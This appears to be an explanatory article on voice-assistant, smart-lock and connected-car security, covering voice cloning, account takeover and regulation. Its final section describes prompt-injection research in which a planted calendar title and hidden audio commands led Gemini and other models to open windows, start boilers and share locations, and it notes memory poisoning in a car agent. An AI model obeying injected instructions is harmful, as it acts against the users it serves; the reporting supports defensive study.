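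Security also depends on which words the software uses to check the speaker's voice. Zhang and colleagues noted that in 2017 Siri checked the voice only on the wake phrase and then accepted a command from anyone. If a child had shouted a command over her mother just after "Hey Siri", Siri would have treated it as her mother's. Apple reported that using the whole request made speaker recognition significantly better.

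### One threshold, four people

Suppose a lock should open only for Ruth, who lives with her husband Sam, their daughter Ella, 13, and their son Jack, 8. Ella sounds a lot like her mother. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the software would accept each person as Ruth in 100 attempts.

| Speaker (invented figures) | Loose threshold | Middle threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
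| Ruth | 99 | 95 | 80 |
| Ella | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Jack | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Sam | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the middle setting, the software refuses Ruth 5% of the time and accepts the other three 5% of the time on average. Engineers call this shared rate the equal error rate and often use it to summarise a whole system. Here the average obscures the main risk, Ella, who gets through 12% of the time, while Sam never does.

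Repeated attempts raise Ella's chance of opening the door. If each try is independent, five tries give her a 47% chance at the middle setting and a 14% chance at the strict one. But if Ruth unlocks the door by voice ten times a week, the strict setting will reject her about twice, and she will probably loosen it or stop using it.

Giving Ella her own profile would help, because the software could then compare her voice with both profiles and find that it fits hers better than her mother's. This doesn't protect against a stranger who happens to sound like Ruth, since he has no profile of his own.

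### Recordings and cloned voices

All these errors involve people speaking in their own voices. A recording of the owner contains the features that the software checks, so comparing voices gives no grounds for rejecting it. Liveness checks are meant to detect recordings.

Voice cloning lets an attacker use words the owner has never said. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) defines a cloning system as one that produces speech for any text while keeping the voice of a chosen person.

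Five years ago, cloned voices passed speaker recognition inconsistently. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) reports a test of Microsoft's commercial speaker-recognition service with 13,000 synthetic clips imitating 90 people. For 62.5% of those people, the service accepted at least one of ten phrases from one of the cloning systems. It accepted nothing cloned from noisy recordings, and cloning from more than ten samples of a person's speech did little to raise the success rate.

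*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) shows that better recognition does little to stop cloned voices. The researchers tested a leading recognition model that wrongly accepted another person's real voice only 0.01% of the time, the same odds as guessing a four-digit PIN. Clones from all three voice-cloning systems tested got past it at high rates. The clones needed 10 to 30 minutes of the target's speech, which many people have already put online. The paper concludes that voiceprint systems used by millions are easy to compromise. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one research model, though weaker products are unlikely to do better.

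A single sentence of recorded speech may be enough to clone someone's voice. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) describes cloning each participant's voice from different amounts of speech, the smallest being one sentence. Every clone scored above 0.70 for likeness on a separate recognition model. The clones were meant to be realistic fakes for testing detectors, and 0.70 is the paper's own mark of quality, so the result doesn't show that a clone made from one sentence would fool a voice-controlled door lock. But it does make it unwise to assume that an attacker has too few recordings, particularly when the attacker is a former partner with years of voice messages.

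Detectors of synthetic speech have a threshold too, and researchers usually compare them by equal error rate. A detector with a low rate on one collection of fakes may do worse on fakes from a new cloning system. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* proposes testing a detector on clones made with varying reference recordings, texts and settings to estimate how well it would detect a range of fakes.

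Even a good detector increases how often the owner is refused. If the recogniser and the detector each independently rejected 5% of her commands, nearly one command in ten would be refused.

### The spoken PIN

The PIN that Alexa asks for before unlocking a door shows that the speaker knows the code, but not which member of the household is speaking if they all share it. According to VentureBeat's *Why unlocking your door with Amazon's Alexa may never be completely safe*, Amazon did not combine the PIN with voice identification, so anyone who learned it could use it. A visitor could learn it by listening at the letterbox. Schlage advises customers to change the PIN regularly, like a password, but the new one can be overheard the first time someone says it.

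Amazon has a stronger version, described in *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills*, in which each person has their own PIN, Alexa also checks the voice, and too many failures lock the method. Amazon assigns this combination a confidence level of 400, which is always higher than the level for a voice alone. But the feature is for custom add-ons, whose developers write their own conversations, and not for the standard smart-home add-ons that lock makers generally use.

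Checking a spoken PIN as well as the speaker's voice adds less security than two checks ought to, because both reach the microphone as sound. One recording of Ruth unlocking her door would contain her voice and her PIN.

The lock maker Nuki tells customers that they currently can't lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, because of the switch to Gemini and a limitation involving the PIN. This removes the need to identify the speaker, but it also takes away a feature that owners presumably wanted.

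### Tying the voice to a body or a phone

A better check would look for something that a loudspeaker cannot reproduce. *Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Kang G. Shin, 2017) describes VAuth, a system built into things people already wear, such as glasses, earphones and necklaces. Speaking makes the surface of the body vibrate. The wearable records this vibration, and VAuth compares it with what the assistant's microphone picked up. If the two don't match, the assistant ignores the command. Even a perfect clone of the owner's voice fails, because playing it doesn't make her body vibrate as speaking does.

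VAuth also checks the whole command, not just the wake word. In a trial with 18 users and 30 commands, it wrongly matched fewer than 0.1% of the time, wherever people wore it and whatever their language or accent. It also stopped replayed recordings and impersonators. The trial was small, and VAuth's designers ran it themselves. A match shows only that the wearer spoke, so a thief wearing the owner's VAuth necklace would presumably pass.

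*WearID* (2020) proposes a similar check without contact. The motion sensor in a wearable device can detect speech through the air, but only within about 25 cm of the mouth. An attacker would need to get a loudspeaker that close to the owner's wrist. The owner would also have to bring her wrist to her mouth, which is inconvenient when her hands are full.

A phone can serve as the device, and people already own one. Face or fingerprint recognition on the phone identifies the person and shows that she has the device, and a cloned voice does not help an attacker pass either check. The drawback is the one the HomePod owner complained about when he asked Apple for a way round the check.

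### A child, a cold, a passenger and a voice outside the car

If Ruth's voice profile keeps learning, her daughter Ella's similar voice can become a lasting problem. Each time Apple's 2018 system accepted Ella as Ruth, it would have stored Ella's voice as an example of Ruth's, making it more likely to accept her again. Apple acknowledged that enough early mistakes would corrupt a profile. But a profile that stops learning after 40 examples won't adapt when Jack's voice breaks, so he would have to enrol again.

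If Ruth is hoarse, her voice may score below the threshold and the system may reject her. Android's voice unlock asked users to set a PIN for this reason. Any system that may reject its owner needs another way in, and an attacker can reach it by failing the voice check. The voice check then adds no security beyond that of the PIN. On HomePod, if Siri misidentifies Ruth, Ruth can correct it by saying "No, this is Ruth." That is a sensible way to find the right playlist, but it should never count towards opening a lock.

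A driver in heavy traffic might ask her passenger to tell the car's assistant to clear the windscreen. Even if the software correctly detects that the voice isn't the driver's, it would be wrong to refuse, because the driver wants it done. More accurate speaker recognition wouldn't solve this problem, because the system also needs rules for what passengers may ask it to do.

If a car has microphones on the outside so that an owner with full arms can ask for the boot to open, anyone on the pavement can also talk to it or play it recordings for as long as they like. Wind and traffic make recognition harder, as Apple found, which tempts the maker to loosen the threshold where strangers have free access. The key in the owner's pocket is better evidence of who is there. If the boot opens only when the key is close, the voice command is just a hands-free way to open it.

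### What a recognised voice may open

Many requests need no speaker recognition. A guest who can reach the light switch, for example, can be allowed to turn on the light by voice. A recognised voice is enough by itself for reading out a calendar, choosing music or filtering answers for a child, and probably for placing an order that the owner can cancel. It is not enough for opening a door or garage, disarming an alarm or unlocking a car, because a single mistake can let a thief in. Camera history also needs more than a recognised voice, although Google lets a matching voice search it, because a burglar can learn from a summary of the day when the house is empty.

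Better accuracy alone won't change this limit, because cloned voices fooled a model that real strangers almost never fooled. Recognition can still serve as an extra condition beside a phone or key, provided that an unknown voice gets less access than a known one. Assistants don't always work that way. Amazon gives developers the example of Mary, a guest in John and Jane's house, who asks for a ride. Alexa doesn't recognise her, so the add-on books the ride on John's account. That is acceptable for a taxi, but a lock that worked the same way could restrict the children it recognised and open for a stranger.

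## Control of the account behind the device

A stranger who can sign in to a homeowner's account with the lock maker can open the front door with the maker's phone app. The command doesn't pass through the homeowner's smart speaker, so the speaker can't stop it, even if it recognises the owner's voice without error, rejects every recording and asks for a PIN that nobody has overheard.

Account takeover means that an outsider gains the same control of an account as its owner. A smart lock maker's servers carry out any command sent with proof of a signed-in account, and nothing in the command shows who is holding the phone. The term doesn't cover a former husband who still has his own login to the family's lock, because the household gave him that access and can withdraw it.

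When Ruth links the lock to Alexa, her Amazon account can also control the door. Anyone who takes over that account can use the devices linked to it. Light Commands describes reaching a Tesla and a Ford through links of this kind, using a laser rather than a stolen login.

### Making a link and cancelling it

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Cross-app Attacks*, set out the exchange behind account linking. In Ruth's case it runs like this:

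1. Ruth opens the Alexa app and picks the lock maker from a list. Amazon creates a random value for this attempt and sends her browser to the lock maker's login page with the value attached.
2. She signs in on that page and agrees to the link. Amazon never receives her lock password.
3. The lock maker sends her browser back to Amazon with the random value and a temporary code. Amazon checks that the value matches the one it issued, so that nobody can slip in a reply from a different attempt.
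4. Amazon's servers send the code directly to the lock maker's servers, which return a long-lasting access token.
5. Amazon stores the token with Ruth's Amazon account and attaches it to every order it sends to the lock.

This is much better than giving Amazon the password, since Ruth can cancel the link without changing anything else. But the token usually gives more access than necessary. Luo and colleagues found that linked services mostly grant every permission they have, so a thief with a stolen token can do about as much as one with access to the whole account. OAuth, the standard behind the exchange, allows narrower tokens. A lock maker could issue one that locks the door and reports its state but cannot unlock it.

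Once the owner revokes a token, the lock maker rejects any order that carries it, whoever sends the order. Many services issue access tokens that expire within hours, along with a long-lived token for renewing them. If the owner revokes the long-lived token, the last access token may keep working for a short time.

Revoking the token doesn't relock a door or sign an intruder out of the lock maker's own app. Removing the lock from the Alexa app may delete only Amazon's copy of the token, and a stolen copy stays valid until the lock maker cancels it. An owner who suspects a break-in should therefore also cancel the link through the lock maker, if the maker offers a way to do it.

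### Links that an assistant could mix up

The exchange works only if Amazon keeps track of which company it is dealing with. That was easy when a website offered a handful of trusted partners, but anyone can submit an add-on to an assistant's store, including someone who wants to abuse the linking process.

Luo and colleagues showed that a malicious add-on could exploit confusion between companies in two ways. In an attack they call cross-app account takeover, the victim links the add-on and the attacker gains access to her account at an honest company, such as the lock maker. In cross-app request forgery, the attacker plants his own permission in the victim's assistant, so the assistant uses his account while she believes it is using hers. This can give him a record of what she does.

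The researchers tested 18 platforms with open stores and found 16 vulnerable, 11 to the takeover attack and five to the forgery. All eight virtual assistants and all four smart-home platforms in the sample were vulnerable, including Alexa and Google Home. On nine platforms, one click on a link was enough to compromise the user. The researchers confirmed the flaws with their own accounts and did not publish a malicious add-on in any store that vets submissions, so the study doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

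The platforms' vetting would have been weak protection, because an add-on links accounts through its developer's own servers, which the developer can make malicious after the review. A careful lock maker can't defend itself either, because the confusion happens at the assistant company. The assistant company can fix this by giving each add-on its own identifier and checking that each reply belongs to the add-on the user chose. Zapier and IFTTT, two services for automating tasks, already did this and were the two platforms that passed.

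Luo and colleagues reported the flaws and worked with the affected companies to fix them, earning $35,000 in bounties. Some of the same researchers then helped draft *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), which gives everyone who uses the standard guidance on threats discovered since the earlier advice.

The lock maker also has to check that an order carrying Amazon's name really comes from Amazon. Hu and Lin (2020), in *Security Vetting Process of Smart-home Assistant Applications*, found 219 Alexa add-ons whose servers did not check this properly, which let an outsider pose as Amazon's cloud. Many of them controlled smart-home devices or electric cars, and all had passed Amazon's review. The count is six years old.

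### Cameras, a thermostat and 7,000 vacuum cleaners

Most takeovers in the home have needed no flaw in the linking process, because people use one password for several services. Criminals steal it from the service with the worst security and try it on the others. In a 2023 case against Amazon's camera company Ring, the US Federal Trade Commission said that intruders had used this method and password guessing to compromise the accounts of about 55,000 American customers in 2019 and early 2020. Some intruders spoke to people through the cameras, including children in their bedrooms. Ring made a second login step compulsory in February 2020.

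In a similar case in 2019, an intruder operated a Milwaukee couple's Google Nest devices. The couple told a local television station the thermostat had climbed to 90°F (32°C) and a voice was talking to them from a camera in the kitchen. Google said nobody had broken into its systems and blamed reused passwords. Nobody was hurt, and the couple were at home to turn the heating down. An intruder who turned off the heating in an empty house in winter could do far more damage.

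In 2021 the security researcher Matt Kunze reported to Google that a person within Wi-Fi range of a Google Home speaker could add their own account to it without the owner's password, and then send it commands over the internet. Google fixed the flaw that spring and paid him $107,500.

In the best-known home case of 2026, Sammy Azdoufal gained access to roughly 7,000 other DJI robot vacuums in 24 countries without stealing a login, according to The Verge. He wanted to steer his own DJI Romo with a game controller, so he extracted the token that identified it to DJI's servers. He found that the token also gave him access to the other vacuums' live cameras, microphones and floor plans. The servers checked that the token was genuine but did not check which vacuum it belonged to, so strong passwords would not have protected the other owners. DJI fixed the flaw on its servers in February.

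### Ransom for a master account

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, gives each of its cars a master account, which is tied to the car's identification number (VIN), according to *Li Auto взламывают в России?* in the Russian motoring magazine За рулем. The owner uses the account to operate the car remotely, turn a phone into a key and give other people access. Until now the account has required a Chinese phone number, so Russian owners, many of whom bought their cars through unofficial importers, relied on virtual Chinese numbers, mostly from a service called eSender.

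Criminals began taking over these accounts in July 2025 and demanding money to return them. Antipov (2026) reports in *Кроссовер за миллионы превратился в тыкву* that they took over the phone numbers with forged documents and recovery procedures, and asked for 200,000 to 250,000 roubles. Another wave began on 28 October 2026, with demands of 35,000 to 45,000 roubles, or about $500 to $600. Alexander Rasskazov, co-founder of an owners' club, knew of at least 20 victims by early November. There are probably more, since many owners don't belong to the club.

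A phone number is a poor basis for an account because it can change hands. If a customer stops paying, the provider may give the number to somebody else, who will then receive any login code the carmaker Li Auto sends to it. *Hackers lock out and extort Li Auto EV owners in Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this deliberately. They allegedly took VINs from leaked databases, searched for expired eSender phone numbers still linked to Li Auto accounts, registered those numbers themselves and moved the cars to new accounts.

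Expired numbers can't explain all of the second wave, because Antipov reports that it also hit owners whose numbers were active and paid for. Nobody has established how those owners lost their accounts. Rasskazov suggests that attackers may have guessed passwords or stolen login details, or that owners may have given their codes to firms that modify the car's software. Several owners told За рулем that they had noticed repeated attempts to log in to eSender shortly before they lost their cars' accounts, and some suspect that eSender's passwords leaked.

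Li Auto's support line told callers that their cars now belonged to other people, and told one that it transfers used cars between owners in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. За рулем suspects that the criminals posed as buyers through this service. If so, the weakness was partly in a customer-service procedure, which a better phone number would not have fixed.

The accounts of what happened to the cars also differ. Cimpanu writes that the attackers locked the doors and the engine. According to Antipov, one owner's instrument panel went dark, and his car required reactivation and disappeared from his app. Another owner could not use his phone as a key, so he started the car with the physical key. Ten minutes later somebody demanded 45,000 roubles. CNews' *Популярные в России автомобили Li Auto взломаны хакерами и превращены в «кирпичи»* (2026) reports that some cars wouldn't start, while За рулем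 found that affected cars still drove, with reduced functions on the central screen. The effects probably varied. There is no evidence that anyone took control of a moving car or got into its driving software.

One safeguard in the cars seems to have worked. After a reset, the central screen shows a QR code, and За рулем reports that an attacker has to scan it before he can control the car remotely. The criminals therefore asked owners to send them a photograph of the screen, supposedly to help. An owner who refused still lost his account, but the criminals could not control his car remotely.

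Sinomach Auto, Li Auto's official distributor in Russia, responded on 2 November. It confirmed the problem, told owners not to pay or share codes, and said it was working with Li Auto on a way to verify the rightful owners and restore their accounts. The companies also plan a login that needs no Chinese phone number. Cars from the 2026 model year already have an email login, and За рулем reports that older cars will get it too, including those that came through unofficial importers. Antipov found no date for this.

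Email is an improvement, since an owner is much less likely to lose an address than a rented foreign number. But somebody who takes over her email can still take the car. A better recovery procedure would use the car itself. The owner can sit in it, hold its physical key and read a code off its screen, and a criminal in another city can't do any of this without her help. The company could also warn the old account and wait a few days before transferring a car, which would be only a small inconvenience to an honest buyer.

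### A default password at two carmakers

On 7 November 2026 the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry published two posts about separate attacks on carmakers that had asked not to be named. Shah and Curry (2026), in *Hacking Two Automakers*, date the American work to early 2026, and The Hacker News' *Default 'admin:admin' Server Password Helps Researchers Hack Two Automakers* (2026) places the tests in February. Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes work on Australian systems that began in July.

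In the American attack, both carmakers' phone apps signed customers in through ForgeRock, a product for managing accounts and logins. The servers had an administrator's console that still accepted its default password, although ForgeRock's maker instructs companies to remove or protect the console before going live. A filter blocked outsiders from reaching it, but the filter and the server behind it interpreted web addresses differently. The researchers could therefore write a request that the filter let through and the server treated as a visit to the console. From there they ran their own code on the machine that handled customer logins.

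They could then open a session for any customer account on the affected servers. If that customer had a connected car, they could see its location and condition, lock and unlock it, and start and stop the engine, as the owner can through the app. In the demonstration they changed the email address and password on an account, signed in through the normal app, and unlocked and started a car while its owner stood next to it. The servers held accounts from several regions, but the researchers ran the complete attack only on American accounts, and only on cars they owned or had permission to use.

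Both carmakers fixed the vulnerability within about two hours of the report and replaced the affected credentials. The speed suggests that the fix was simple once they knew about the problem.

The owner would have had little chance of noticing. Changing the email address and password did not sign her out of her app, and the researchers could send the account's alerts to their own phone, according to The Hacker News. Even if she noticed and changed her password to remove an intruder, his session might survive, as hers did. Companies should end every session and cancel every link when a password changes, or at least offer to, and they should send a warning to both the old and new email addresses.

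The Australian attack began with a number plate, which anyone there can use to look up a car's VIN. Shah found a tool for the carmaker's staff on the open internet that led from the VIN to the customer's account. The code that the carmaker's site sent to every visitor's browser also contained an administrator login for the identity system. The login was meant for a test setup. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) lists two other weaknesses, a filter that the researchers bypassed and a faulty second login step.

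Together the two attacks covered cars in Australia, the United States and Canada. Neither post reports that criminals used the flaws or mentions whether anyone checked. Shah doesn't give a date for a repair in Australia. The July work is more worrying for anyone relying on a quick fix, because the carmaker's Australian login system was still open months after the American one had been repaired.

Earlier, in June 2024, Shah, Curry and others found flaws in Kia's website for dealers, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical flaws in Kia's remote system* (2024) describes. An attacker needed only a number plate, and could reach any Kia with the remote-control hardware, even if its owner had no active subscription. Kia repaired the flaws before the researchers published, and SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers* mentions no known misuse.

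That November the pair got into Subaru's connected-car service through a website for its employees. The site let them reset an employee's account without the usual confirmation, according to IT Brew's *Subaru security bug allowed hackers to remotely track vehicles* (2025), and its second login step was easy to bypass. They could start, stop, lock and unlock cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* adds that they could see a year of each car's movements to within 5 metres. Subaru fixed the problem within 24 hours, according to ThaiCERT (2025).

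In all of these cases, the way in was a system for staff or administrators. Even with a long password and every security option in the app turned on, a customer still depends on how well the company protects the people and machines that can override her.

### Where car flaws are

Öz (2026) reports in *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* that researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden classified 413 published car vulnerabilities from January 2022 to September 2024 by where they occur. External applications, such as phone apps and online services, had the largest share at 36.2%. Chips and the software built into them had 23.5%, and telematics, the systems that record and transmit data about the car, had 14.8%. The share for external software has grown since a comparable study covering 2010 to 2019.

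These figures count published flaws, not thefts. Only 17 of the flaws appeared in the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and many of the 413 can't be exploited remotely. The counts also partly reflect where researchers have looked.

The study probably understates the risk from login servers, though, because it drew on a public database that mainly records defects in software products. The default password at the two carmakers was a mistake in how they ran ForgeRock, so it would not normally appear there, and neither would a careless transfer of a used car.

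### What a linked assistant adds

The criminals and researchers in these car cases got in through apps, phone numbers and login servers. None of them used an assistant, and the cars would have been just as exposed if assistants did not exist. Linking an assistant does change the risk in a few ways, mostly for the worse.

Linking a smart lock to voice assistants adds accounts that can open the door. Ruth's lock may now accept commands through her accounts with the lock maker, Amazon and Google. If, as an illustration, each account had an independent 1% chance of being taken over by an outsider in a given year, the chance that at least one would be taken over is 1 − 0.99³, or nearly 3%. Amazon and Google probably protect logins better than a small lock company does, but their accounts are more attractive to steal because they hold email, shopping and payment cards.

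The assistant account also puts devices from many makers behind one login. An intruder in the lock account can open the lock, but one in the assistant account may get control of the lock, the heating, the cameras and the car, and with Gemini also the homes that other people have shared with Ruth. He can ask in plain language which devices there are and what they can do, so he doesn't have to learn five apps.

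A thief who has Ruth's Amazon password could presumably set a new unlocking PIN in the Alexa app, so a spoken PIN may not stop him. A thief in her Google account would still need to know the PIN, because the lock maker checks it, unless he also controlled her account with the lock maker. This is a good argument for having one company check the PIN and another hold the login.

An assistant's maker can also give it less control over a device than the device's app has. Gemini, for example, leaves door locks to the Google Home app. This helps when someone picks up an unlocked phone or gets hold of a chat window, but it does little against account takeover, since the same Google login opens the Google Home app.

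Owners can take some simple and fairly effective steps. A second login step on both the assistant's account and the device maker's account stops most attacks that use reused passwords. A unique password for each account does too, and Srijita Basu, one of the Swedish researchers, recommends one for car accounts. She also suggests checking which services have permission to use the car's data. The same check is worth making for a lock, because an old link to an assistant that nobody uses any more still has a working token.

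### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover most of these products in Europe and Britain. The dates are as they stand in December 2026.

| Rules | Products covered | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products sold in the EU, with the online services they need to work; cars have separate rules | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
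| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | Consumer products that connect to the internet or a home network | Since 29 April 2024 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, lorries and buses | In the EU, new models since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |

The British law is the simplest. A maker may not ship products with a shared default password, must publish a contact for reporting security problems, and must state how long it will supply security updates. The password ban would stop somebody getting into a camera with a password printed in the manual. It applies to passwords on the product, so it probably would not have covered a default password on a company's login server, and it does not stop customers reusing their own passwords.

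The Cyber Resilience Act treats the maker's cloud service as part of the product if the product can't do its job without it. A smart lock and the servers that unlock it will therefore both have to protect against unauthorised access. The Act classes smart-home assistants, smart locks, security cameras and alarms as "important" products. Their makers may assess their own compliance only if they follow approved standards, and otherwise need an outside assessor. Makers will generally have to supply security updates for at least five years.

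Most of that is still a year away, but the duty to report already applies, including to products that were on sale before the Act. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. The duty is less clear when criminals log in with reused passwords, as they did at Ring, because the product may have no vulnerability to report.

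Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to run a management system for cyber security throughout a vehicle's life, and an approval authority must certify that system before it approves a new model. The regulation's list of threats begins with the servers that communicate with vehicles, so it covers attacks like Shah and Curry's. The carmaker must also monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. But the authority mostly judges whether the company has suitable processes, and a company that has them can still forget to remove a console. The United States and Canada don't apply the regulation, and the complete attack on the two carmakers involved American accounts and cars.

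None of these rules specifies how a company must check a person's identity before restoring her access to an account or transferring a car to her. They all impose general duties that a regulator could interpret as requiring specific checks. Until a regulator does so, each company decides how much proof to require from a caller who says she has bought the car and lost the login.

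## Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads or hears

Suppose Ruth, using her own account on her own phone, asks Gemini what she has on this week. Her calendar holds a stranger's invitation whose title contains an order to open a window. If Gemini carries out the order, the window opens even though nobody has stolen her password or imitated her voice.

This is called prompt injection. Someone places instructions in material that an assistant reads or hears, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the user. The material can be an email, a web page, the name of a shared file or a voice in the background. Defending against it usually depends on provenance, the record of where an instruction or piece of data came from. In the case of Ruth's window, a correct record would show that the question came from her and the order came from whoever sent the invitation.

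The remedies for an account takeover don't help against a prompt injection, because the attacker never enters the account. Changing Ruth's password doesn't remove the invitation from her calendar, and the assistant sends the command to the window through her own session with a valid token.

A misunderstanding can also make an assistant do something the user didn't want, as when the Lynk & Co assistant turned off a car's headlights. An injected instruction is different because an attacker intends the result and can reword the instruction and try again. An assistant that goes wrong once in 10,000 ordinary requests may be good enough for honest users, but an attacker will look for wording that makes it go wrong every time.

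### One stream of text

An LLM receives a single sequence of words and word fragments. Before each reply, the assistant's software builds this sequence from the maker's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's latest request and anything the assistant has looked up. The model then predicts what should come next from the whole sequence.

Older software solved a similar problem by keeping commands and data apart. A program that searches a database for a customer can send the search command and the customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever somebody typed there. An LLM receives commands and data together in one sequence. Its maker can put markers around the calendar entries and train the model to treat everything between them as information, but the markers are part of the same sequence, so text inside an entry can imitate them. Training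 gives the model a strong tendency to ignore such text but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Deleting everything that looks like an instruction wouldn't work, because people often want an assistant to act on what somebody else wrote. A user might reasonably ask it to set the heating the way the landlord's email suggests. The same email would be an attack if it made the assistant change the heating when the user had asked only for a summary. A filter that sees only the email cannot tell these cases apart.

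Assistants that process audio directly have the same problem with voices. Ruth's request and the sound of the television behind her arrive in one recording, and the model has to distinguish the words meant for it from the rest.

### An invitation that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, tested this kind of attack on three Gemini-based assistants: the web app, the phone app and Google Assistant. They sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it, Gemini switched on the boiler, opened the windows or operated the lights in the apartment. The attacker needed the user's email address, an ordinary computer and less than a day to prepare. The researchers used only their own accounts and filmed the results.

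The window and boiler attacks were among 14 scenarios. In others, Gemini deleted calendar events, started a video call that showed the user, or leaked email subject lines through the phone's browser.

The wait for a "thank you" bypassed a safeguard that Google had already built. In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator plans each request and starts smaller agents to carry it out, such as one for the calendar and another for Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent keeps its working material private and returns only its result. An instruction in the calendar therefore could not make the calendar agent start the Google Home agent.

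But reading a calendar returns a list of event titles, so the orchestrator received the planted title and kept it in the conversation. The title contained an instruction to wait for an ordinary reply from the user. When the reply came, the orchestrator began a new round of planning with the planted text still in the conversation, and started the Google Home agent itself, which it was allowed to do. The delay probably also makes the attack harder to recognise, since a user who sees a window open after saying thanks has little reason to suspect an invitation mentioned a minute earlier.

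The attack worked only if the invitation reached the calendar. Google Calendar lets users choose whether invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded to the email. Nassi and his co-authors expect that most people keep the default. The stricter settings would stop a stranger but would do less against a former friend or a spouse, who may be the more likely attacker when the target is a particular home.

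### How serious, and what Google changed

The researchers rated the scenarios with an adapted version of ISO/SAE 21434, a standard that carmakers use to assess security risks. They scored each attack's impact on money, daily life, safety and privacy, took the highest score, and combined it with a score for how easy the attack was. Ten of the 14 scenarios were rated high risk or worse. The window scenario was rated critical, and the boiler and lights scenarios were rated high.

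The window got its top rating for the risk to privacy, because somebody could photograph a resident through it. The researchers rated the risk to safety, that a burglar could climb in, one step lower. Many householders would reverse the two ratings. Giving a boiler and a lamp the same rating also seems too coarse, because a boiler that runs for days in an empty apartment can cost much more.

The researchers also estimated how much a set of defences would lower the risk. They scored ease of attack on six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 was the easiest for the attacker, and averaged the scores.

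| Factor | When tested | With the proposed defences (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 |
| Opportunity | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 |
| Action needed from the user | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and anything from 0.6 up to 1.2 as "unlikely". The new average brings the window down to medium risk and the boiler and lights to low. One extra point on any factor would be enough to raise the average to 1.33 and return the window to high risk. The estimate also assumes that an attacker would now need a cluster of specialised processors, months of work and inside knowledge of the defences. Nobody tested that assumption, and prompt injection has so far required few resources.

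Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix the vulnerabilities. Google's full statement, which the researchers published on the study's website, lists stricter handling of links, a classifier that filters out malicious instructions, and wider use of confirmations, including for device control. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes, but it gives no success rates. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers filmed an attack switching on a boiler.

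Google had described several of these protections before the paper came out, but the researchers say they were either ineffective or not yet in place during the experiments. Users are better protected now than in those experiments, though people outside Google cannot tell by how much. The Gemini app also won't unlock doors itself, even when the instruction is injected.

### A second voice under the user's own

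Newer Gemini models still have this problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, attacked assistants while the user was speaking to them, by playing a second command underneath the user's voice. The earlier ultrasound and laser attacks had to wake a silent device, but here the user has already started the conversation.

The attack is both signal injection, because nobody present speaks the second command, and prompt injection, because the model treats that command as part of a genuine user's request. The researchers strengthened the hidden audio so that it would remain detectable under the louder voice, and worded the command to sound like an update to the current task.

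They tried ten ways of disguising the command on 11 models. Some disguises were inaudible, some sounded like noise, and some were plain speech the user was unlikely to understand, such as a foreign language. The models ran in a closed test environment with more than 50 simulated functions, and an attack counted as successful if the model's response and function calls followed the attacker's intent. Another LLM helped judge success, which may have introduced some errors.

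Averaged over all models and disguises, 49.37% of attacks succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable model, followed 69.10% of the hidden commands, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the least vulnerable, followed 26.95%. Flash-Lite's rate is lower partly because it often fails to follow instructions of any kind. With no attack under way, it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests correctly, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Choosing a less capable assistant therefore doesn't make a household secure.

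The foreign-language disguise is the most worrying for a home. It worked 72% of the time on average and 90.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. It needs no ultrasonic equipment, and somebody in the room would hear it but might take it for a radio. In a small physical test with three other models at distances of 2 to 5 metres, it succeeded in 10 of 12 cases. Whispering worked 6% of the time.

The attack often stops the assistant from completing the user's request, which gives the user a chance to notice. Gemini 3 Pro completed 41% of genuine requests while under attack, less than half its usual rate. The models failed at the user's task more often when the two voices overlapped more. At half a metre, the attack's success rate fell from 69% with the loudspeaker directly in front of the device to 28% with it at the side.

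Finally, the researchers tried the attack on a phone built around Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant. Over 600 trials, twenty volunteers from their laboratory asked for the weather and a travel route while hidden commands played. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed anything. With commands in dialect, volunteers often heard a voice but did not understand it. In a separate demonstration, the phone shared its live location with the attacker by text message. The study didn't test a smart speaker or a car, and it tested smart-home control only in a sandbox, without real locks or heaters.

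### False entries in a car's memory

An injected instruction can also remain in effect after the conversation ends. Many assistants keep notes about a user's preferences and use them later, so an attacker who can add a note can influence how the assistant handles future requests.

Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, studied this with a simplified design for a car. One agent talks to the driver and remembers preferences, and a second turns the driver's wishes into a driving strategy. A fixed safety check that uses no AI then compares the strategy with physical and legal limits, such as safe acceleration. The researchers ran the agents on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

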